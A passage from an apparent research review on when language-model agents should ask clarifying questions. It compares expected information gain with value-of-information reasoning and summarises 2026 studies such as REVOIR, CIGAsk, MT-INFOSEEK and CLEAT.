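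### Were any requests already complete?

A model can learn from its rewards that asking nothing is sometimes best only if its training includes requests that need no questions. Sun and colleagues' training dialogues all began with "I want to create a scientific diagram", which leaves everything open. When people started with a partial draft in one test, Nous asked 7.6 questions instead of 17.3, so it does adapt to what the user has already supplied. But these drafts still had gaps, and Nous was never tested on a complete request.

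Huang and colleagues hid information in every task and did not penalize questions, so a model trained this way has an incentive to use all five. InfoPO's tasks also begin with missing information that the model has to find out. Its conversations became shorter during customer-service training, which suggests that the model learned to drop useless turns, but the training included no set of complete requests from which it could learn to ask nothing.

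SAILOR's test problems all had missing numbers as well. By design, it asks only about numbers that the description does not contain, so it should ask nothing about a complete problem unless the language model has added numbers of its own. This rule works because a program can check whether a number appears in a text, which is much harder for a requirement such as "suitable for beginners".

An agent can also resolve some incomplete requests without asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks. They found that in 89.1% of the cases where information was missing, the agent could look it up, for example by checking a booking or the company's rules. In the other 10.9%, the user had to supply it. A reward based only on entropy would give full credit for asking a customer for a ticket number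 that is already in the database.

Li, Wu and Meng included complete requests when training CIGAsk, their method for ambiguous questions. In their main collection, 84% of the questions were clear. The model lost 0.3 points of reward if it asked for clarification of a clear question or failed to ask about an ambiguous one.

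## When is a question worth asking at all?

The researchers set CIGAsk's penalty of 0.3 for a needless question by hand. EIG has no such penalty and is never negative, so by that measure asking another question is always at least as good as not asking, even if the answer makes no difference to anyone. The programs in the earlier sections mostly stop for other reasons, such as reaching a turn limit or having only one candidate left.

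Another common rule is to stop asking once the entropy falls below a fixed threshold, but this ignores how much the answer matters. A program that is equally uncertain about a font colour and a budget limit would ask about both or about neither. To treat them differently, it has to compare what it could achieve after an answer with what it could achieve now.

### What an answer is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out this comparison for business decisions, such as choosing between a farming process with a known profit and one that needs costly trials. They take each possible result of an experiment, find the action that would then be best, and average the payoffs of those actions over the results. Their list of experiments includes making no observation, so they can use the same calculation to decide whether to experiment. Ronald Howard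 developed the idea further in *Information Value Theory* (1966), where he argued that probabilities alone cannot measure how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

The value of information of a question q is:

V(q) = Σ P(a | q) maxₓ E[U(x, T) | a, q] − maxₓ E[U(x, T)]

Here x is an action and U(x, t) is its payoff if the target is t. The first term is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected payoff of the best action now. A question is worth asking if V(q) is greater than its cost.

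Suppose a program has to book a train, and there is a 90% probability that the user wants to travel on Monday and a 10% probability that they want Tuesday. Booking the right day scores 1 and booking the wrong day scores 0. Booking Monday now has an expected score of 0.9, while asking for the day first guarantees a score of 1, so the question has a value of 0.1. If the effort of reading and answering it counts as a loss of 0.15, the program should book without asking. The table shows how this changes with the circumstances.

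| Question and circumstances | EIG (bits) | Value | Ask at a cost of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which day? Right day pays 1 | 0.47 | 0.1 | no |
| Which day? Right day pays 10 | 0.47 | 1 | yes |
| Which day? Right day pays 1, wrong day loses 1 | 0.47 | 0.2 | yes |
| Which day? Right day pays 1, one answer in ten is wrong | 0.21 | 0 | no |
| Tea or coffee? Each equally likely, no effect on the booking | 1 | 0 | no |

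EIG is the same in the first three rows because it depends only on the probabilities. In the fourth row, the program assigns both days equal probability after the answer "Tuesday", so Monday is still as good a choice as Tuesday. The answer gives 0.21 bits about the day, which the booking depends on, but it cannot improve the booking. The question about drinks has the highest EIG but no value, since the program would book the same train whatever the answer.

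Like EIG, the value of information is never negative, because a program can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. But the value of information has the same units as the cost of asking, so the cost can be subtracted from it directly, whereas subtracting the cost from EIG requires someone to decide what a bit is worth.

### Choosing the question and deciding whether to ask it

The formula assumes that the program acts right after the next answer, which makes it a poor guide at the start of a long search. Suppose the program has one guess at the eight animals, and a correct guess scores 1. Guessing now scores 1/8 on average. After "Is it a mammal?", four animals remain whatever the answer, so a guess scores 1/4 on average. After "Is it a cat?", a guess scores 1 if the answer is "yes" and an average of 1/7 if it is "no", which also averages 1/4 overall. Both questions therefore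 have a value of 1/8, as does every other yes-or-no question that could get either answer. Their EIG differs, at 1 bit for the mammal question and 0.54 bits for the cat question.

Looking only one question ahead can also make a program stop too soon. At a cost of 0.15 each, neither question appears worth asking on its own. But three questions that each halve the list would cost 0.45 and guarantee a payoff of 1. The net payoff is 0.55, compared with 0.125 for guessing now.

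Grand and colleagues use both measures in Collaborative Battleship, their version of the game. The Captain has to find four ships on an 8 × 8 grid with at most 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions, in any order. The aim is to sink every ship with as few shots as possible, and questions do not count as shots. At each turn, a program does the following:

1. It picks the question with the highest EIG from those that a language model proposes.
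2. For each possible answer, it finds the tile that would then be most likely to hold a ship, and averages these hit probabilities over the answers.
3. It multiplies the average by 0.95. If the result is higher than the hit probability of the best shot now, the Captain asks the question, and otherwise the Captain shoots.

Suppose the best shot now has a 50% chance of hitting. After a "yes", its chance would be 80%. After a "no", a different tile would be best, at 40%. If both answers are equally likely, the average is 60%, or 57% after the discount, which is still above 50%, so the Captain asks. The discount replaces an explicit penalty for asking. If the best shot already has a 95% chance or more, the Captain always shoots, because the discounted average cannot exceed 95%.

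### Better questions, shots and decisions

The researchers first had 42 people play 126 games in pairs. Each hit added 20 cents to the bonus and each miss took off 10, while questions were free. Captains still used only 8.2 of their 15 questions on average. Some pairs asked most of their questions before shooting, and others alternated between questions and shots. Pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because more careful players asked more.

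Grand and colleagues also tested language models as Captains, with GPT-5 answering the questions. They replaced parts of each model's play with calculations. To choose shots, a program kept a large sample of possible boards, reweighted it after every answer and fired at the tile most likely to hold a ship. The targeting score in this table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found, and a perfect game scores 1. Each version played 54 games. A question's EIG could be at most 0.53 bits at the error rate they assumed.

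| What the program calculates | Llama-4-Scout: EIG (bits) | Llama-4-Scout: score | GPT-4o: EIG (bits) | GPT-4o: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Questions | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Shots | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Questions and shots | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Questions, shots and when to ask | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Better questions nearly doubled Llama's EIG but raised its score by less than 0.03, while better shots raised the score by 0.32 with almost no change in the questions. The models had been getting useful answers but couldn't work out from them where to shoot, much like the imitation-trained models that asked good questions about films and then recommended the wrong one. Once the program chose the shots, better questions raised Llama's score by another 0.06. A question's value depends on how well the questioner can use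 the answer, which EIG does not measure.

The rule for when to ask added 0.02 to 0.03, which is a small gain for a test of 54 games. It spread the questions over the game, whereas Llama on its own tended to use them up at the start. Both models still used nearly all 15 questions. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help, asked only eight questions per game, and did not improve significantly when the program chose its questions or shots.

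A program that asked nothing and always fired at the most likely tile scored 0.61, the same as the people, and needed 28.8 shots. Llama needed 21.0 with all three calculations and about 15 questions, so each question saved about half a shot on average. In the human game, a saved miss was worth ten cents, so a question would have been worth about five cents, and less to players who made poorer use of the answers. People who left questions unused may have felt that the gain was not worth typing a question and waiting for the reply.

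In the researchers' version of *Guess Who?*, the player doesn't have to decide whether a question is worth asking. The player can ask eight questions without penalty and has one guess among 100 characters, so the best policy is to use all eight questions. Choosing them by expected information gain (EIG) raised Llama's success rate from 30% to 45%, and calculating the guess as well raised it to 72%.

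### Asking first or correcting later

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the value of information to ambiguous requests. Their method, REVOIR, was published in September 2026 and requires no training. In its question-answering version, a language model lists five interpretations of the request, rates how well each fits the conversation, and proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each interpretation in mind, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores that draft. The value of asking is:

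V(ask) = Σ P(a | q) V(act after a) − C(q) − C(a)

C(q) is the user's cost of reading the question, and C(a) is the cost of writing the reply. REVOIR asks if V(ask) is higher than V(act), the value of responding now. If the response ends the conversation, V(act) is its expected payoff minus the cost of reading it. If the user can object, V(act) also includes the expected result of a second attempt:

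V(act) = R + E[R′ − C(correction)]

R is the expected net payoff of the first response, and R′ is the expected net payoff of the second. The added term is zero if the user accepts the first response.

This can reverse the decision about the train. Suppose correcting a wrong booking reduces the payoff by 0.15, the same as answering a question, and the mistake does no other harm. With a payoff of 10 for the right day, asking first yields 10 − 0.15, or 9.85. Booking Monday without asking yields 10 − 0.1 × 0.15, or 9.985, because the user has to correct the booking only one time in ten. Booking without asking is therefore better here despite the high stakes, which justify a question only if the mistake is hard to undo.

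Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that EIG is a special case of the value of information. If the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the program assigns to the true target, the expected payoff is the negative entropy. If there are also no costs, the value of a question is its EIG. EIG is therefore the right measure for someone whose only aim is an accurate belief. The researchers used this result to build a version of REVOIR for close comparison, which replaces the task payoff with the negative entropy (rescaled to between 0 and 1) and keeps the costs.

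### Tests on ambiguous questions

The first test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a collection of questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. REVOIR and the EIG version had the same word limits, which set the penalty for long messages. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 380 test cases.

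| How the program decides | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information (REVOIR) | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| EIG minus costs | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Prompting scored slightly higher in both settings but needed about twice as many questions and corrections. However, REVOIR used about four times as many tokens as prompting. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that knew the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, so all of these methods missed much of the possible improvement.

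With the highest word limits, the difference between the two measures was larger. REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, while the EIG version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked only 2.6 questions, while the EIG version still asked 8.5. The EIG version kept reducing uncertainty that no longer affected the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, the EIG version and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

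A question has little value when one response can cover every likely interpretation. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it often listed the actors from several versions of a film, and these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring favoured this strategy because it did not penalise length. The strategy would not work for a task such as booking a train, where the program has to choose one option.

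### Tests on household tasks

The second test, ADAPT, simulates cooking for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. The table shows the results for users who were not in the training data or the examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied (%) | Questions |
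|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6 | 0 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 36.8 | 2.4 |
| STaR-GATE (trained) | 33.5 | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained) | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, beliefs about whole sets of preferences | 33.0 | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate belief about each preference | 49.5 | 2.2 |
| The same, with examples of other users | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Knows all preferences | 65.5 | 0 |

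REVOIR with examples satisfied more preferences than the model that always asked, while asking less than a tenth as many questions. But the rule for when to ask cannot be the main reason, because all three versions of REVOIR use it and ask roughly two questions, yet their results range from 33% to 56%. Using a separate probability for each preference accounts for a gain of 16 points, and adding examples of other users accounts for another 6. The test included no version based on EIG, so it does not show that the value of information was the better measure.

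### When payoffs and costs are unknown

A chatbot rarely knows how much a wrong answer would harm the user or how unwelcome a question would be at that moment. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that act on their own initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the burden of an interruption from the burden of answering, and note that a system usually cannot observe whether a person is free to be interrupted. They also treat staying silent as an option with its own value, since the missing information may turn up without a question.

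Raiffa and Schlaifer answered this kind of objection by arguing that leaving the numbers out makes a decision more arbitrary, and complained that statisticians regarded conventional cut-offs such as .05 with "superstitious awe". A fixed confidence threshold for asking is arbitrary in the same way, because it implies a price for the question that nobody chose. A program that acts once it is 90% sure treats a question that would settle the matter as costing a tenth of what is at stake, which is 50 cents for a five-dollar lunch and 500 dollars for a 5,000-dollar journey.

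A rough estimate of a question's cost is often enough. In the first train example, any cost above 0.1 leads to the same decision, so the program does not need to distinguish 0.15 from 0.5. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend formal analysis only where the decision maker expects it to be worthwhile.

Users could also set the penalty for asking. REVOIR lets them say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within the limit has no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises to 1 at twice the limit. This is easy to specify, but it penalizes long messages rather than interruptions, so a short question has no penalty even if it is the fifth in a row.

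Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the score for every question or correction, then compared the methods at their best settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR scored highest whenever the penalty was more than 0.008 without corrections, or 0.002 with them. Its advantage therefore does not depend on an exact penalty, although choosing the best setting still requires a rough idea of it.

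Permission is different, because an estimate of what the user would approve cannot replace it. Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a strict limit on what a system may do, one the system must verify rather than infer from the user's behaviour. An agent that is 99% sure the user would approve a payment still has to ask, even if the calculated value of the question is too low to justify asking it.

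The program's beliefs are also uncertain, and the decision to ask is especially sensitive to them. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the starting belief may hardly matter once the data are in, but whether to collect any data can depend critically on it. This is a problem for language models, which can be far too sure of a target before they have asked anything. If all five of a model's interpretations lead to the same answer, REVOIR will assign no value to asking a question, even if the user meant something else. REVOIR also has the model score its own drafts, so a model that overrates its first answer will ask too little.

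Simulated users may make corrections look more dependable than they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 cases. People would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and the researchers judged that six of those ten conflicted with what the user had meant. People can't correct mistakes they don't notice, so a program that relies on corrections will sometimes act when it should have asked.

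## Does training on better questions teach a model when to ask?

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant for "a train to Paris tomorrow". A model needs four abilities to handle this well. It has to notice that the departure time is missing and choose a useful question, such as whether the person would rather leave in the morning or the afternoon. It also has to stop asking once it knows enough to book, and then book a train that fits the answer.

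An EIG reward scores only the choice of question. The other three abilities could still improve as a side effect, and several experiments from 2026 provide some evidence on whether they do.

### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

A model that can tell informative questions from uninformative ones must represent, to some extent, what is still uncertain. When only one animal is left, every question has an EIG of zero, and the same is true when a request is already complete. A model that could detect this could then act instead of asking.

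Training on better questions can also indirectly teach a model when to ask. If a model asks poor questions, the answers rarely help, so training on final results teaches it not to ask. Once its questions improve, asking leads to better results, so the same training should make it ask more often when information is missing.

Training on better questions may not teach a model when to ask, because standard GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Two questions worth 1 bit and 0.5 bits get scores of +1 and −1, the same as two questions worth 0.02 and 0.01 bits. The model learns which question is better, but not that a question worth 0.02 bits is hardly worth asking, so it doesn't learn when to stop. DPO has the same problem when both outputs in every pair are questions.

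Twenty questions also doesn't teach a model to notice whether it is missing information. The target is always unknown at the start, so opening with a question is never wrong. Guessing too early does little harm in the game, because ASIG penalised a wrong guess no more than any other question and play continued, whereas a travel assistant that guesses wrong could buy the wrong ticket.

### What a fair test needs

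A test with only incomplete requests can't show whether a model notices missing information or always asks. It needs complete requests too, and the prompt must not reveal which kind each one is. Ideally the two kinds are nearly identical, such as the same request with and without a departure time, so that the model can't tell them apart by length or style.

The test should also report over-asking (asking when nothing is missing) separately from under-asking (failing to ask when something is), because a single accuracy figure can mislead. In the main collection that Li, Wu and Meng used for CIGAsk, 84% of the questions are clear, so a model that never asks makes the right decision 84% of the time.

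*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, flags questions as needless when they ask about something the task states clearly, repeat an earlier question, or belong to a series of three or more that improves the result too little to justify its length. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary question collections into dialogues with a checklist of points. The simulated user reveals information only when the model asks for it, so researchers can trace a wrong answer to the point the model failed to ask about. Researchers can separately test how well models use the answers by giving several models the same finished dialogue.

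To credit an improvement to question training, researchers also need to compare the model with one that had the same training without the reward for questions.

### From twenty questions to medical interviews

Hartmann and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training with a reward that includes EIG transfers to other tasks. Without further training, the two models they had trained with ASIG on the game of twenty questions played the doctor in MediQ, a benchmark in which a doctor model questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice question about the case. At every turn, an abstention module has the doctor decide whether it has enough information to answer or should ask another question.

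The researchers report how often the doctor committed to a wrong answer and how often it kept asking when it could already have answered correctly. Together with overall accuracy, these rates divide the cases into four groups. The first and last rows of this table are calculated by subtraction.

| Outcome (% of cases) | 7B, before | 7B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to a correct answer | 36.1 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
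| Committed to a wrong answer | 36.1 | 33.4 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Kept asking needlessly, correct in the end | 10.6 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Kept asking, wrong in the end | 17.2 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 23.6 |

After training, the 7B model committed to an answer in 69.3% of cases, down from 72.2%. Most of the drop was in wrong answers, which looks like better judgement, but declining to commit rarely led to a correct answer instead, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. The 14B model committed slightly more often after training, and most of its additional answers were wrong.

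These changes can't be attributed to EIG. Hartmann and colleagues regard asking informative questions and recognising when to commit as distinct skills, and they gave each its own reward. The outcome reward trained guessing, and they did not test the two rewards separately. The effects are also small. With a thousand cases, a rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a change of 2.7 points could be due to chance.

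Hartmann and colleagues link the 7B result to the fact that the model makes specific guesses more readily in the game. That explanation fits poorly, because a model that has learned to guess earlier should also commit earlier in MediQ, and this one committed later.

MediQ also doesn't test whether a model notices a gap unprompted, because the abstention module prompts it to check for one at every turn, which doesn't happen in an ordinary chat. Final accuracy is also a weak measure of asking on MediQ, because a model can often answer correctly without asking anything. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that Qwen3-30B answered 58% to 69% of MediQ's questions correctly from the opening information alone, compared with 86% to 91% with the full record. ΔBelief-RL's tests on new tasks, such as customer service, measured success and didn't count needless questions.

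### Rewarding the question and rewarding the decision

CIGAsk comes closer to a fair test, because its data include both clear and ambiguous questions and the model chooses whether to ask or answer. Li, Wu and Meng trained versions with and without each of its two added rewards, the information-gain reward from the frozen model and the decision bonus. The bonus adds 0.3 when the model asks about a question labeled ambiguous, in addition to the penalty of 0.3 for a wrong decision.

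Every version of Qwen2.5-7B was also trained with an outcome reward and started from a model that never asked questions. The test had 1,952 questions about financial tables and texts.

| Additional reward | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) | Answer overlap, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
| Decision bonus | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
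| Both | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

The information-gain reward alone doubled how often the model asked about ambiguous questions, without changing how often it asked needlessly. This is the best evidence for transfer, and it fits the indirect route. The method subtracts the average gain of a group's questions from each question's gain, so the reward mainly ranks questions against each other and gives little direct encouragement to ask. Better questions probably meant that asking improved the final answer more often, so the outcome reward reinforced asking.

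Even so, the model didn't ask for clarification on 83% of the ambiguous questions. The bonus, which uses the labels, had a far larger effect. It also improved the questions the model asked. Without it, about twice as many failed, typically because the model answered its own question or just restated the request.

Adding the information-gain reward to the bonus made the model ask for clarification more often, on both ambiguous and clear questions. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, as in the collection as a whole, the model asked about roughly 35 more ambiguous questions and 150 more clear ones. With both rewards, about three in five of the questions it asked about needed no clarification. Its answers still scored higher because the scoring didn't count the user's time.

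However, each row comes from a single training run, and CIGAsk uses a belief-change reward rather than EIG. With an EIG reward, the signal that a clear question needs no clarification would have to come from the model's own beliefs.

Prompting did not work as a substitute for training. When Li, Wu and Meng told the untrained model to reason at each step and then ask or answer, it asked for clarification on 41.0% of the clear questions and only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones.

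### Noticing that something is missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, published in August 2026, measures several of the four abilities separately but does not train models. Its benchmark, MT-INFOSEEK, has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and general knowledge. It builds on QuestBench, which Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang published in 2025. Each QuestBench problem lacks exactly one fact, so a model needs only one correct question and does not have to decide when to stop.

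MT-INFOSEEK hides up to four facts from the model. Suppose Alice is calm only if she is both kind and patient, and the model has to find out whether she is calm. If it learns that she isn't kind, it can answer at once, but if she is kind, it also has to ask whether she is patient. In the logic, mathematics and gene problems, a program can check after every reply whether the known facts settle the answer. Researchers can therefore judge whether the model stopped asking at the right time separately from whether its final answer was correct.

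When asked how many facts a logic problem was missing, the models called only 0.6% of the problems complete. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. They had even more trouble naming the missing facts, and when there were two, no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of problems.

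Every one of these problems was incomplete, so a model that called everything incomplete would have scored zero. The 0.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models noticed when information was missing. When the models went on to solve the logic problems, the prompt told them that the initial facts were insufficient and that they must ask.

The mathematics prompt contained no such warning, and some models then failed to ask for the missing information. On the harder set of problems with one missing number, Qwen3-30B asked an average of 0.46 questions per problem, so it asked nothing in more than half of them. GPT-5-mini asked one question per problem, which is the correct number.

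In the logic results, models were more likely to gather enough information when their first written reasoning named the specific facts they lacked, while a general remark that more information was needed made almost no difference.

Agents on longer tasks often don't ask any questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session and Claude's 50%. These rates don't measure unnecessary questions, so GPT-5.2 may be better at noticing gaps or may just ask more often. All three developers have since released newer models.

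### Stopping too early and too late

On the logic problems in MT-INFOSEEK, models can stop too early, by answering before they have enough facts to determine the answer, or too late, by asking more questions once they do. This table gives the percentage of tasks with each result. The timely percentage is 100 minus the two error percentages.

| Model | One fact missing: early / timely / late | Three facts missing: early / timely / late |
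|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 / 41.5 / 58.5 | 4.5 / 14.0 / 81.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.7 / 26.8 / 71.5 | 14.2 / 6.8 / 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 / 73.2 / 21.3 | 59.5 / 13.5 / 27.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.0 / 19.5 / 51.5 | 72.5 / 4.2 / 23.3 |

With three facts missing, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stopped at the right moment about equally often, but when they erred, GPT-5 kept asking and Gemini answered too soon. Which error is worse depends on the penalty for each question. There was no penalty here, so GPT-5's extra questions did not hurt its results.

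Much of Gemini's early stopping doesn't show up in its final accuracy. In the tasks with three missing facts, Gemini had enough information only 40.5% of the time but gave the right answer 67.5% of the time. The answer is either true or false, so a guess is right about half the time.

The same model can err in different directions on different subjects. With three facts missing, GPT-5 stopped too early in 4.5% of the logic tasks but in 19.8% of the gene tasks that asked for a network's final state. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested under fewer conditions, stopped too early more often in the logic tasks (62%) than in these gene tasks (11.7%). If untrained models have no general sense of when to stop, a model that learns to stop at the right moment in a guessing game may not do so elsewhere.

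The decision to stop asking also matters more when more information is missing. Across the models, gathering enough information correlated with the quality of the early questions when one fact was missing (0.60), but hardly at all when three were (−0.05). Its correlation with the number of turns rose from 0.19 to 0.66. Models could often recover from a first question that missed if they kept asking. An EIG reward improves individual questions, but many of these failures came from asking too few.

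### Good questions and poor conclusions

For the game of twenty questions, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* divides each question's EIG by the entropy left at that point, which gives the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. With 200 everyday things as targets, the average share was 16.4% for gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, and 16.1% for Qwen3-30B. But gpt-oss-20B identified 11% of the targets, while Qwen3-30B identified 26.5%.

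The researchers then gave several models the same finished dialogues and asked each to name the target. Stronger models were correct more often. Since the questions and answers were identical, the difference must come from how well the models used the answers.

In the logic problems, by contrast, models answered correctly when they had all the missing facts, so most failures came from not obtaining them. Better questions and better decisions about when to stop asking would help with those problems, while some twenty-questions players mainly need to reason better from the answers they receive.

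### A separate signal for asking

Information gain can also directly train the decision to ask. In *StreamDuo*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a model that comments live on video games it has never seen. When it can't identify something on screen, it can send the current images to a second model, which looks the thing up in the game's wiki and replies two seconds later.

A separate output of the commentator decides every second whether to ask. To create training labels for it, the researchers took lines from human commentators and measured how much an ideal answer would help a frozen copy of the model produce each line:

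g = log P(line | answer) − log P(line | no answer)

If g is above 1 natural-log unit, meaning that the answer makes the line at least 2.7 times as probable, the moment two seconds earlier is labelled as a time to ask. All other moments are labelled as times not to ask. The gain is small for a character the model already recognises and for a tactical remark that no wiki entry would help with.

This avoids the problem with relative scores because it compares each moment's gain with a fixed threshold, not with the gain of other questions. The training data also contain many moments when asking is unnecessary. The information-gain labels worked better than a simpler rule that marked every moment when the human named something. The model used 9.2% of the names the human commentators used when trained with these labels, compared with 7.9% under the simpler rule.

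The finished system was tested with three policies for asking on 2,470 clips from ten games. The name score combines how many of the human's names the model used with how many of the model's names were right.

| When the model asks | Human's names used (%) | Name score (0 to 1) | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.4 | 0.127 | 3.54 |
| Every three seconds | 19.9 | 0.105 | 3.36 |
| When the trained signal says so | 11.6 | 0.141 | 3.53 |

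Asking constantly produced many more correct names but even more wrong ones. With the trained signal, the model asked only 264 times, about once every nine clips, and got the best name score. That score was only slightly better than the score for never asking, and the judged quality was the same. Further training in how to use the answers raised the share of names from 9.2% to 11.6%, a larger gain than learning to ask had produced.

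StreamDuo doesn't choose what to ask, since it always sends the current images. It also queries another program, which repeated questions don't annoy. The threshold of 1 was not based on how much an interruption bothers a person.

### Predicting whether a question will help

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the decision to ask on results instead of information. In its example, both available flights are on the same airline, so the program should ask when the user has to arrive rather than which airline they prefer.

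CLEAT starts several continuations from the same point in a dialogue. In some, the program first asks about a particular missing detail. In others, the model proceeds as it likes, and may still ask questions of its own. The difference in average results is the label for that question:

ĝ = average result after asking − average result after proceeding

A small predictor learns to predict these labels, and the program asks only if the predicted difference is positive. Unlike the value of information for an ideal decision maker, this difference can be negative even when there is no penalty for asking, because a real model may misuse the answer.

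Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared CLEAT with other ways of training Qwen3-4B, including three information-based rewards: InfoPO, IGPO and one listed here as the goal-belief reward, which rewards questions that raise the probability assigned to the user's true goal. IN3 tests whether a model asks when a request is incomplete and proceeds when it is complete. AskMind measures correct answers to questions with missing information. The figures are averages over three runs.

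| Method | Right decision, IN3 (%) | Correct answers, AskMind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.7 | 38.7 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 71.0 | 44.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 66.1 | 39.7 |
| Goal-belief reward | 66.7 | 42.9 |
| InfoPO | 68.2 | 46.3 |
| IGPO | 66.7 | 45.3 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 77.5 | 43.9 |
| CLEAT | 84.0 | 48.4 |

The information-based rewards raised the share of correct answers by four to eight points over the untrained model. They improved decisions about whether to ask by only one to two and a half points, which is less than the variation between runs. Prompting the untrained model to reason first worked better for those decisions than any of the rewards. These results are the strongest evidence against transfer, although none of the three rewards is EIG, and IN3's single accuracy figure doesn't separate over-asking from under-asking.

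CLEAT's lead on IN3 is large, but the method also supplies a fixed list of details to ask about. A more controlled comparison changed only how the program picked questions to try out during training. In all six settings, choosing them by predicted value gave better results than choosing them by estimated information gain. Compared with no guidance, information gain improved results in four settings and worsened them in two, airline and telecom customer service. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the model needed for the task.

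The right moment to ask also changes as a model learns, because a question helps more as the model gets better at using answers and less as it gets better at working alone. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor early in training, results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across the six settings.
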